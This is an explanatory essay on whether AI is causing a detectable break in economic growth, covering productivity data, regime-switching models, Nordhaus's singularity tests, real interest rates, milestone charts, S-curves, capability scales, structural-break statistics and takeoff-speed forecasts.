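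The evidence by industry is mixed. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) describes unusually fast growth in that sector since generative AI arrived. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Stephen Brown of Capital Economics saw a large contribution from AI, because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment fell. But employment could have fallen for other reasons, and one sector can grow quickly without changing the national trend.

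Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a small set of industries accounted for most of the national productivity gains. Industries that used more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but this explained little of the overall change. Li likewise found that among the four sectors that use AI most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services had clearly increased its contribution to national growth.

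### A 25% chance of high growth

In his 28 May speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the president of the St. Louis Fed reported a 25% chance that the United States was in a high-growth period in the first quarter of 2026 (Musalem, 2026). His staff estimated the probability using Kahn and Rich's method.

The method assumes that trend growth is always in one of two regimes. Kahn and Rich's original estimates were 2.9% a year for the high-growth regime and 1.3% for the low one. To see the trend through the noise, they combine output per hour with pay per hour and consumer spending per hour worked, both adjusted for inflation. Growth theory implies that all three should rise together in the long run as technology improves. A fourth series, hours worked, helps to remove the effects of booms and recessions. For each series, the model has the form

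series = common trend + business cycle + noise

The model then compares how likely the data would be under each regime, allows for the chance of a switch between them, and updates the probability every quarter.

A simplified calculation using only productivity shows why one strong quarter is weak evidence of the high-growth regime. Quarterly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, while average growth in the two regimes differs by only 1.6 points. If the quarterly variation follows a bell curve, growth of 4.9% is about 1.3 times as likely in the high-growth regime as in the low one. Someone who had put the probability of the high-growth regime at 25% would raise it to about 31%. The first estimate of that quarter's growth, 3.6%, would have raised it only to 28%.

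The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies a different version of the method to output per hour and TFP separately. For the last quarter of 2025, it estimates a 57% chance of a high-growth regime based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. Using only data up to 1997, the results were similarly unclear even though the 1990s boom had already begun, and output per hour again pointed more strongly to high growth.

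Kahn and Rich's model has a good but imperfect record. It would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years, well before economists agreed on it. In mid-2005 it began to point to a return to low growth because pay was rising slowly. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, and by November 2006 the model again indicated a strong trend. Li dates the slow period from 2005, so the earlier result was probably right and the revised data probably made the later one wrong.

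AI might cause a similar problem. If owners of capital receive most of the gains, pay will lag behind output, which will lower the model's estimate of underlying growth. BLS reports that real hourly pay rose by 0.7% over the past year, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. The 25% could therefore be too low.

But even certainty that the US is in the high-growth regime would not be evidence of a singularity. The US has spent decades growing at that rate without leaving its long-run line. The model has only two regimes, so it would also classify growth of 10% or 15% as high.

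### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus designed tests for a more extreme change, in which cheap computing makes the whole economy's growth accelerate without limit. Whether this could happen depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs. If they can do so easily, firms spend a growing share of their money on computing as it gets cheaper, and its rapid progress drives more of total growth. If they can't, the inputs that computers can't replace hold growth back, as in the Baumol effect.

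He tests for seven trends that should appear as a singularity approaches. Productivity and wages should grow faster and faster. Capital's share of income should rise, and capital per unit of output should increase at an accelerating rate. The prices of capital goods should fall faster. Computers and software should make up more of the capital stock, and information goods more of consumer spending.

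Only two of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were positive when he published them. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of computers and software in the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

Recent US figures would not change the overall result much:

| Indicator | What the theory predicts | Recent evidence | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
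| Productivity growth | Accelerates | 2.3% a year since 2019, against 2.2% since 1947 | No |
| Real hourly pay | Accelerates | Up 0.7% in a year | No |
| Capital's share of income | Rises | Workers' share at 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 | Yes |
| Capital per unit of output | Rises ever faster | More investment since 2023, over too short a period to judge | Unclear |

The data-centre boom has probably kept the share of computers in the capital stock rising. But Musalem mentions strong demand for memory chips and electricity, so the boom has also made it less likely that capital goods are getting cheaper at an accelerating rate.

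The record-low share of income going to workers is the most interesting change, but it is weak evidence on its own. That share was falling long before generative AI, and economists have also blamed trade and the market power of large firms. The wage test could come out negative even during a singularity. Wages accelerate in Nordhaus's model because workers have more and more capital to work with, but if AI replaced workers outright, growth could explode while wages stagnated. Accelerating productivity would be the hardest result to attribute to other causes, and the economy has not passed that test.

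### What interest rates suggest

Investors might see a break coming before it appears in the statistics. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2024), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that investors would then demand much higher long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. Rates should rise whether people expect a good singularity or a fatal one, because people who expect to be rich soon or to die soon have less reason to save. Those who expect to be rich also have more reason to borrow.

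The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth in income per person. (This r is unrelated to the returns to research.) The constant ρ (rho) measures impatience, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 1.9% gives a real rate of 2.9%. Expected growth of 15% gives 16%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also compared countries and found that real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth.

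Actual rates have risen but remain far below 16%. The real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from below zero in 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025. According to Li, markets in September 2026 expected the Fed to raise its short-term rate to about 4.25% by mid-2027. If inflation fell back to the Fed's 2% goal, that would be a real rate of a little over 2%. Musalem notes that the Fed held its real rate above 3% during the productivity boom of the 1990s.

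Some of the increase in rates may have nothing to do with expected income growth, because building data centres requires borrowing whether or not they ever pay off. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes this investment as pushing rates up now, with weaker housing investment offsetting the effect. AI could also push rates down. Musalem cites research in which AI displaces workers and increases inequality, which reduces the natural rate of interest.

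Current yields are hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that a growth explosion is likely, but investors could still think one possible. With the values of ρ and γ above, if investors see a 10% chance of 15% growth and a 90% chance of 1.9%, the real rate on a 30-year bond rises from 2.9% to only about 3.25%, a change that would be hard to detect. The bond is worth almost nothing to people who have become extremely rich, so its price depends mainly on the 90% of cases in which they haven't. Even a 50% chance of 15% growth raises the rate only to about 5.2%. The same arithmetic applies to extinction.

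Investors and forecasters may also be wrong. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) compares ten-year productivity forecasts with actual growth. Forecasters raised their expectations to 2.5% a year by 2004, just before growth fell to 1.3%, and had lowered them to 1.3% by 2023, when growth may have been picking up again. Their forecasts closely follow the recent past, so they are least useful when a trend changes.

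### How long could the gains stay hidden?

New technologies take time to spread, so the absence of a break in the statistics is weaker evidence than it looks. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, notes that scientists had established the principles of electric power by the 1840s and Edison developed commercial lighting in 1879, but productivity surged only after the First World War. Factories first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else where it was. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory floor. Daly compares banks that use AI to check loan applications to factories that had only replaced the steam engine.

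Firms also have to pay for this reorganisation before they benefit from it. Suppose a company's staff spend a year learning to use AI and redesigning their work. Statisticians count the hours but not the new way of working, an investment that no one sells, so measured productivity falls. When the new way of working starts to help, output rises without a matching rise in measured inputs, and productivity may look better than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues called this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021.

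Early data can also fail to show an acceleration. Daly notes that the official figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no sign of faster productivity growth, but later revisions showed that the faster growth had begun before 1995.

These are good explanations for the present figures, but each has a limit. Hidden investment can conceal faster growth only while its share of total output keeps rising. Suppose hidden investment starts from zero, and total output, including the hidden part, grows by 4.5% a year while measured output grows by 2.5%. Hidden investment must then reach about 9% of total output after five years and 18% after ten. That 18% is about the share the whole US private sector now spends on measured investment. If total output grew by 15% a year instead, hidden investment would pass 20% of it within two years. The J-curve could therefore conceal a modest change in slope into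 the early 2030s, but it couldn't conceal an explosion for more than a year or two.

Spending on data centres has a similar time limit. Technology companies usually write off servers over five or six years, so the equipment they bought in 2025 has to earn back its cost by about 2031. If TFP growth is still around 0.7% then, it will be hard to argue that the investment is about to pay off.

Slow adoption can explain a longer delay. Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and growth accelerated about eight years later. Musalem said the same about AI in May 2026. An equally long delay from then would last until about 2034, and one as long as electricity's would last for decades. But this explanation fits only forecasts in which AI spreads slowly, because explosive growth by 2030 is inconsistent with a delay until 2034.

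GDP growth would have to rise from 2.1% to 15% to match the most extreme scenario that Jones and colleagues modelled for 2030. If it rose by the same factor each year, it would reach about 3.4% by mid-2027, 5.6% by mid-2028 and 9% by mid-2029. If growth were still near 2% in late 2028, almost the entire acceleration would have to happen in little more than a year.

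## How much of a curve's shape comes from the way it is drawn?

Many charts in the singularity debate lack fixed scales like the years and dollars on a chart of US income. Their makers decide which events to include, how to space out time or what counts as a unit of capability, and any of these choices can bend or straighten a line.

### Milestones that crowd towards the present

One of Kurzweil's best-known charts covers evolution and technology from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and its vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. One version uses milestones that Modis collected, which he lists in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). The Greek city-states are dated 2,437 years before 2000, and the next milestone comes about 1,000 years later. The gap after the Renaissance,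 539 years before 2000, is 316 years, and the gap after radio and the car, 100 years before 2000, is 50 years. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present.

Someone choosing milestones could produce this line even if nothing had accelerated. Suppose they pick three for every tenfold span of the past, spaced evenly on a logarithmic axis. Those between 1,000 and 10 years ago would fall roughly 1,000, 464, 215, 100, 46, 22 and 10 years back. The gaps are about 536, 249, 115, 54, 25 and 12 years, each 54% of the time from the earlier milestone to the present. A list made the same way in 1900 or 1600 would have exactly the same gaps.

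*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the general derivation. If each milestone's age is a fixed fraction q of the previous one's, then

gap = (1 − q) × age

and on two logarithmic axes this is a straight line with a slope of 1. People make such lists because they know and care more about recent events. A list-maker today might reduce the sixteenth century to the Reformation but name television, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet for the twentieth.

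*A Cute Gimmick* (2006) imagines drawing up the list in 1906. The printing press would be 450 years old, the steam engine 200, the railway 100, the telegraph 70, the telephone 30 and radio 12. By Kurzweil's reasoning, that list would imply that humans would transcend biology around 1945.

Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and found that the singularity should already have been imminent. Kurzweil rejected the extension, as he did when Kelly used the chart. He is right, because an axis that measures time before the present on a logarithmic scale never reaches the present, let alone the future. (Roodman's time axis, stretched so that a hyperbola looks straight, measures time before the curve's end date instead.) But Kurzweil maintained that the chart shows past acceleration, which the recency objection disputes.

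In his talk *The accelerating power of technology*, Kurzweil (2005) answered the charge that he had picked points to fit the line. He had plotted 15 lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and Carl Sagan, none of them compiled to make his point, and they formed the same line, slightly thickened. Modis says that only 12 of the 15 were independent, that one of the others consisted of his own guesses, and that he had added the dates to another.

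Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, offers better evidence of agreement. He compares the list from Modis with one by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The two men used entirely different sources, and only one milestone has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Yet the number of milestones per year fits nearly the same formula:

rate = C/(T − t)ᵝ

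For the first list, C is 2.05, β is 1.003 and the end date T is 2029. For Panov's list, C is 1.89, β is 1.01 and T is 2027. Korotayev had serious doubts about the choice and dating of the milestones, but he took the match between the two sets of values as a sign of a real regularity going back four billion years.

The habit of listing three milestones per tenfold span would produce the same match, with a β of exactly 1 and a C of 1/0.536, or 1.87. The close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because the chart covers about nine powers of ten, so doubling a gap moves its point by only about a thirtieth of the chart's height. Panov calculated an end date of 2004, a year after he first presented the list, which is about what we would expect if the recency objection is right.

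Independent lists answer the objection that Kurzweil picked the points, but every list-maker still looks back from the present. Some of the acceleration is surely real. *A Cute Gimmick* accepts that technology changes faster than living things evolve, and estimates of world output, which don't depend on a choice of milestones, also show faster growth. But we can't tell from the chart how much of its slope reflects real acceleration and how much comes from people remembering recent events better than older ones.

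Modis raised the objection against his own data after someone told him that Facebook was as important a milestone as the internet. His method may add to the problem. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he sorted 128 events into time bins that widen geometrically with distance from the present, and took one date from each cluster. Dates chosen this way tend to have gaps that shrink towards the present whatever happened in history. He now counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the latest milestone and expects the next around 2050. In 2012 he had expected the next milestone in 2033, while the exponential version of his curve put five between 2009 and 2021.

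### Is every exponential the start of an S-curve?

The second argument from Modis applies to ordinary charts too. He holds that all natural growth follows S-curves of the form

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the midpoint. Once the curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early part is 1/(1 − p) times as high. The difference is 5% when p is 0.05, 15% when p is 0.13 and 100% at the midpoint.

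If people notice a departure from an exponential only once it reaches 15%, a series that still looks exponential has reached at most 13% of its ceiling. The ceiling is therefore at least seven times the present level, but this reasoning sets no upper limit. To get one, Modis adds that nothing below about a tenth of its final size can seriously affect society, just as a seedling that small can still be eaten by rabbits. From this and three examples, he concludes that a technology grows at most about 14-fold after it starts to matter.

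Computing contradicts that limit. Computers already mattered a great deal in 1993, when Intel's Pentium processor had about three million transistors. By 2022 the largest processors had over 100 billion, more than 30,000 times as many.

His other forecasts have a mixed record. He fitted an S-curve to US data up to 1988 and correctly predicted that AIDS would level off at a little over 2% of deaths by the mid-1990s. But in 2005 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, and about three-quarters of the world's people are now online. He also expected US GDP growth to slow progressively from 2013, but GDP grew 2.1% in the year to mid-2026, about the same as in 2013.

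The ceiling of a fitted S-curve is unreliable because the early part of the curve contains plenty of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling. For world population, an S-curve fitted to twentieth-century data levels off at under 10 billion people, while one fitted to data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take 75%.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve but expects a new technology to take over as the old one levels off. Whether the total keeps growing exponentially depends on how much higher each new ceiling is. If a new technology arrives every ten years and each has ten times the ceiling of the last, the total grows about tenfold per decade for as long as the series continues. If the ceilings are instead 1, 10, 50, 100 and 120, the total levels off.

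Modis expects the second pattern, because he thinks a series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve. He also thinks product generations get shorter as the larger curve nears its ceiling. For example, Windows Vista lasted 57% as long as Windows XP before Microsoft replaced it, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long. From this he calculated that Windows technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted. But Windows 10 lasted longer than XP, with more than six years before its successor arrived.

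### Computing since 2000

Computing is a good test because both men made forecasts about it. In 2012, Modis expected the number of transistors per processor to grow at most eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Thorstad gives a 33-million-fold increase between 1972 and 2022, which is about 25 doublings, or one every two years. At that pace the number grows 32-fold in a decade, so processors passed Modis's ceiling well before 2022.

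In his 2005 talk, Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to be ready before ordinary chips reached their limits. Under his 2001 double-exponential formula, $1,000 would buy about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second at ordinary 32-bit precision. That is about 900 times fewer. Nvidia advertises a much higher figure, but it counts 4-bit calculations and assumes the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. The last column of the table gives the average doubling time since 2000, starting from the 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 that Kurzweil's formula gives for that year.

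| Measure | Calculations per second for about $1,000 in 2025 | Average doubling time since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 12 months |
| Graphics card, 4-bit with skipping | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 15 months |
| Graphics card, 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 21 months |

Four-bit arithmetic is useless for most scientific simulations but often good enough for running a language model. So for some AI work, price-performance has kept doubling about every 14 months, the rate the formula gives for 2000, while for other work the improvement has slowed considerably. One card is only a rough measure, but the gap from the formula is too large to be explained by the choice of card.

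Neither forecast did well. New kinds of computing did take over, as Kurzweil's account requires, but they were parallel graphics processors and less precise arithmetic instead of molecular circuits, and they kept growth going without accelerating it. A straight line from 2000 would have been a better forecast than either the double exponential or an S-curve about to flatten.

### Capability has no natural unit

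Researchers can count calculations but not units of AI capability, so they use stand-ins such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, its time horizon or its score on a capability index. Plotting one of these measures against another gives a curve, not a straight line.

A capability index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that they determine the score through an S-shaped formula. In its simplest form,

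score = 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose the best model's ability rises by one point a year, a benchmark has a difficulty of 3, and each point of ability quadruples the time horizon.

| Year | Index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 27% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 4 | 4 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 88% | 17 hours |
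| 6 | 6 | 95% | 68 hours |

All three columns describe the same models, but their curves have different shapes. The index forms a straight line. Growth in the benchmark score speeds up until year 3 and then slows down, as if progress were running out. The time horizon gains more in the last year than in all the earlier years combined.

The time horizon forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis here only because each point of ability multiplies it by the same amount. Someone who can manage a two-week project may need little extra skill to manage a four-week one. If so, each further point might multiply the horizon by a growing factor, such as 4, then 6, then 10. The horizon would then curve upward even on a logarithmic axis while the index rose as steadily as before, and forecasters might take the curve for superexponential growth.

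We can turn any series that keeps rising into a straight line by changing its scale. For example, we could define a model's capability as the date when any model first reached its level. The frontier would then advance by one year per year, even during an intelligence explosion. Nobody would want to use this scale, but we can't show that it is wrong from benchmark answers alone.

The unit of an index rests on the assumption that scores on every benchmark rise with ability according to the same kind of S-shaped formula. The curve can be steeper for some benchmarks than for others, so that a small gain in ability produces a large gain in score. If the formula or the steepness is wrong for the newest benchmarks, the index may bend when models start to take them, even though the models are improving as steadily as before. Such an error could contribute to the recent bends in the index and time-horizon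 trends.

### What survives a change of scale

Some conclusions don't depend on the choice of unit. In the example above, a model that scores higher on the index also has a higher benchmark score and a longer time horizon. A sudden jump appears on the same date on every scale, although its size differs. An abrupt change in slope also appears on the same date, as long as the conversion between the scales is smooth. If the index in the table began rising by two points a year after year 3, the time horizon would switch at the same time from quadrupling each year to growing 16-fold each year. But changing the scale can remove or reverse a gradual bend.

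Changing the scale also leaves time lags unchanged, as long as the models stay in the same order. If a cheap model matches the score that the best model had eight months earlier, it is eight months behind on any such scale.

The same is true of the input needed to reach a fixed score. For example, Tadepalli's 3.2-fold yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score on a science test does not depend on whether going from 60% to 70% is a large or small improvement. If the factor rose to 10 a year, relabelling the scores could not hide the change. But the choice of test would still matter, since developers may have worked harder on some skills than on others.

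### New and nearly free goods

Looking for a break in GDP has the advantage that money is a natural unit, but GDP can miss much of the benefit from goods that are new or nearly free. To calculate real growth, statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If use of a product grows by 50% a year, it adds 0.5 percentage points to GDP growth when it accounts for 1% of spending, but only 0.05 points when it accounts for 0.1%. A product that becomes almost free therefore loses nearly all its weight, however much people use it.

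New products cause another problem. Suppose people spend $100 million a year on translation, and then a free chatbot does the same work and much more. If statisticians treat the chatbot as a separate product with no price, spending on translation falls by $100 million even though people get more translation. Statisticians also tend to add new goods to their price indexes only after some of the steepest price falls.

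Like hidden investment, these errors can hide a break only if they grow. To hide an acceleration of three percentage points, the missing growth would have to rise by as much, for example from 0.5 to 3.5 points a year. After ten years, the additional missing output would equal about a third of measured GDP.

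## Which observations would tell a break from a continued trend?

Even with a perfect measure of progress, it takes at least two surprising values to distinguish some kinds of break. In the invented series used to illustrate them, a level shift, a slope change and continuing upward curvature all triple to 1,200 in year 30. A forecaster who expects another tripling will predict 3,600 for year 40. The level shift gives 2,400, the slope change 3,600 and the curving path 4,800.

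The table extends this rule to five hypotheses. The forecaster always projects the latest growth rate forward, and inputs such as researchers, money and chips keep growing at their old rate.

| Hypothesis | Successive doubling times | Growth relative to inputs | Next forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same line | Constant | Unchanged | Small errors in both directions |
| Level shift | One short, then the old length | Higher once, then back to normal | Too low, then too high, then about right |
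| Steeper line | Shorter, then constant | Higher, then constant | Too low once, then about right |
| Hyperbolic growth | Each shorter than the last | Keeps rising | Too low every time |
| S-curve | Each longer than the last | Keeps falling | Too high every time |

If inputs also start growing faster, a series can move to a steeper line while growth relative to inputs stays the same, and the doubling times alone would not show this.

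Real series are noisy, so a run of forecast errors in the same direction is better evidence of a break than a single large error. If errors were random, five in a row would all be in the same direction only one time in 16. Roodman checked past forecasts of world output for runs of this kind.

### How long a hyperbola stays hidden

Suppose a quantity follows a simple hyperbola and will reach infinity in 20 years. It starts growing at 1/20, or 5%, a year. The table compares it with an exponential that grows continuously at 5%.

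| Years elapsed | Hyperbola | Exponential | Hyperbola's lead | Hyperbola's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.333 | 1.284 | 4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.000 | 1.649 | 21% | 10% |
| 15 | 4.000 | 2.117 | 89% | 20% |
| 18 | 10.000 | 2.460 | 307% | 50% |

The lead doesn't reach 4% until a quarter of the remaining time has passed, and later revisions to the data could create or remove a lead that small.

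The comparison also makes detection look too easy, because it assumes that the observer already knows the right exponential. Someone with only the first five years of data would probably fit an exponential to them. An exponential that matches the hyperbola at the start and in year 5 grows at about 5.8% a year and stays within 1% of the hyperbola between those points. Even over ten years, an exponential that matches both ends stays within 6% of the hyperbola.

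The growth rate gives a clearer signal, since it has doubled by year 10. But growth rates are also much noisier than levels.

### How many years of data a change needs

If growth in income per person rose from 1.9% to 2.9% a year, after fifty years people would be about 63% richer than on the old trend. Yet economists might need more than a decade to be confident that growth had changed.

Suppose that annual growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An average over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n points. Analysts commonly want a difference of at least two standard errors, so a rise of one point requires

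2 × 2/√n = 1

which gives n = 16 years. The wait depends on the square of the change, so a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect. The modest AI boost on the Dallas Fed's chart, 0.3 points a year, would take about 178 years to reach two standard errors, but it lasts only ten.

This calculation assumes that the analyst knows the old average and the date of the change, that one year's deviation has no effect on the next, and that growth remains as variable as before. If the analyst has to estimate the old average from 64 years of data, the wait rises from 16 years to about 21. If instead 30% of each year's deviation carries over into the next year, the wait rises to about 30 years. Even under the original assumptions, 16 years gives only an even chance of detecting the change, because random variation is as likely to put the measured average below the threshold as above it. An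 80% chance requires about 32 years.

A jump to 10% growth would be far easier to see. It is 8.1 percentage points, or four standard deviations, above the old average. If growth followed a bell curve, chance would produce such a year less than once in 30,000 years. But extreme years are more common than a bell curve predicts. US income per person grew by more than 10% in 1936, during the recovery from the Depression, and again during the mobilisation for the Second World War, and income later returned to its long-run trend. One year at 10% would therefore show that something unusual had happened, but not that the change would last, which would take several such years to establish.

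The 16-year wait also assumes that shocks are permanent, so that if a recession lowers income by 3%, income grows from the lower level and never catches up. Economists say such a series has a unit root. If income instead returned to its trend line after every shock, the same 2-point variation in growth would usually keep income within about 1.4% of the line. One extra point of growth a year would put it 3% above the line after three years, more than two standard deviations.

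It is hard to tell whether US income returns to its trend line after a shock or stays off it. Charles Jones's forecast, which extended the line from 1929 to 1987, was off by only 5%. This seems to favour a return to the line, but so small an error would not be surprising if shocks were permanent. Permanent shocks of 2 points a year would typically move income about 15% away from the line in 58 years.

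Noise also makes hyperbolic growth take longer to detect. If income growth of 1.9% a year were the early part of a simple hyperbola, income would reach infinity in about 53 years. With permanent shocks and the same 2-point variation, average growth would take about 27 years to rise two standard errors above 1.9%. By then growth would be 3.9% a year, and income would reach infinity about 26 years later.

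### Searching for the date of a break

A structural-break test compares how well one growth rate and two growth rates fit the same data. Suppose that an analyst has n years of growth rates and suspects a change in a particular year. The analyst first uses the overall average to predict every year and adds up the squared errors, S₁. Using one average before the suspected date and another after it gives a smaller total, S₂. The statistic

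F = (S₁ − S₂) ÷ (S₂/(n − 2))

compares the improvement with the remaining noise. In a long series without a break, F exceeds about 3.8 only one time in twenty, so analysts usually treat a higher value as significant.

That threshold is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. If someone tests ten dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the results are not fully independent, but testing every possible date still produces far too many false alarms. Someone who sees a kink in a chart at 2023 and then tests only 2023 has the same problem, because they used the data to choose the date.

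*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) describes the standard solution. The analyst calculates F for every permitted date, takes the largest value and compares it with a higher threshold that allows for the search. When only average growth can change and the search covers the middle 70% of the data, the threshold is about 8.7 instead of 3.8, which corresponds to a difference of about three standard errors rather than two. The stricter threshold alone would lengthen the 16-year wait to about 35 years.

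Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this method to several breaks by choosing the set of dates that minimises the total squared error. There are about 20 billion ways to place five breaks in 300 quarters of data, but those quarters contain only 45,150 possible unbroken segments. A computer can therefore calculate the error for each segment once and use the results to find the best combination without checking every one. Adding breaks always improves the fit, so the thresholds also have to allow for the number of breaks.

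Allowing for several breaks matters for US productivity, which grew quickly until 1973, slowly until the mid-1990s and then quickly again. Casini and Perron note that a test for a single break can miss this pattern, because there is fast growth both before and after any date chosen as the break. They recommend first testing for any number of breaks up to a limit, such as five.

Permanent shocks can also cause false alarms. They make a series with a unit root wander, and on a chart it can look like a straight trend that bends several times. An analyst who assumes that the series always returns to its trend line may count each bend as a break. Perron's *Dealing with Structural Breaks* (2005) treats this problem as a central theme, and Casini and Perron describe newer tests for a change in slope that work whether or not the series has a unit root.

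A test for a break can give a significant result even if growth only drifted upwards, because two averages fit drifting growth better than one. A hyperbola can therefore produce a significant "break" in a year when nothing special happened. To distinguish an abrupt change from a gradual one, the analyst can fit a curve for each to the early data and compare their forecasts of the later data. Philippon used this method for productivity.

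The most recent years are the hardest to test for a break. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reports that analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the data, where the tests are unreliable. For US output per hour since 1948, this means that a break after about 2015 can't yet be tested. A break in 2023 would become testable only around 2036. Starting the data in 1995 would make it testable by about 2028, but with less information about the earlier growth rate.

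A break can take years to recognize, as with the acceleration in US productivity growth in the mid-1990s. Van Norden reports that the statistical evidence was not significant until the late 1990s, and that economists mostly came to accept the change around 2000. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, tested US manufacturing productivity for breaks and found evidence of a change in the mid-1990s, but the estimated date was around 1994 in some series and 1997 in others.

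Revisions to the data can also reverse a finding. Van Norden ran a test designed to detect recent breaks on each published version of Canada's productivity figures, and the conclusions varied considerably from year to year. In Kahn and Rich's regime-switching estimates, the probability that the US had been in a low-growth period in early 2006 rose from under 10% to over 95% and then fell below 60%, all within four years.

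### Jumps measured in years of progress

Sudden jumps are easier to identify than changes in slope. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate arrived at once. In its example, a technology improves by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead of schedule.

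AI Impacts studied 38 trends, including the heights of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the strength of computer chess programs. Twenty of them had at least one jump worth at least ten years of progress. They had 88 such jumps in total, 39 of which were worth at least a century. But many occurred in sparse or erratic data, and only ten events caused a jump of over a century that clearly departed from an established trend.

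These figures overstate how common jumps are, since AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain them. The two AI trends it studied, chess strength and image recognition accuracy, had no jump of even ten years.

Whether a development counts as a break can depend on the measure. In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. But Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons put explosive power per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend, but did not clearly produce a jump in explosive power per dollar.

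Jumps were also more common in features of a product, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to its overall purpose or value. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. This suggests that an AI benchmark is more likely to jump than GDP, which adds together many products and industries.

Whether an observation counts as a jump also depends on the curve assumed for the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola. The hyperbola fitted the earlier warships so well that their other jumps disappeared. But it also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, and it seems nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about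 forty years.

Jumps often came with a change in the growth rate. The growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct jumped in 1987, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. We should expect some overlap, because the first result from a much faster trend can itself look like a jump. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the old growth rate will return after a jump.

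Some jumps were predictable. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one finally made the crossing non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone could have predicted this jump by tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by tracking crossing times alone.

Measuring jumps in years of progress can hide large advances in fast-moving fields. Ten years of progress in US income per person is a gain of about 21%. But if AI time horizons double every 131 days, as they have since 2023, ten years of progress is a 250-million-fold gain. An AI model could therefore improve enormously on its predecessors and still not count as a ten-year jump.

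### Christiano's doubling test

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether AI would visibly speed up the world economy before its most dramatic effects. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would complete a doubling within four years before it began its first doubling within one year. These doublings require annual growth of about 19% and 100%, respectively. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

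Christiano mainly argues that someone usually builds a worse version of a technology before the best one. A slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already be very valuable, so investors would fund it and companies would use it. The economy should therefore grow very fast before it grows extremely fast.

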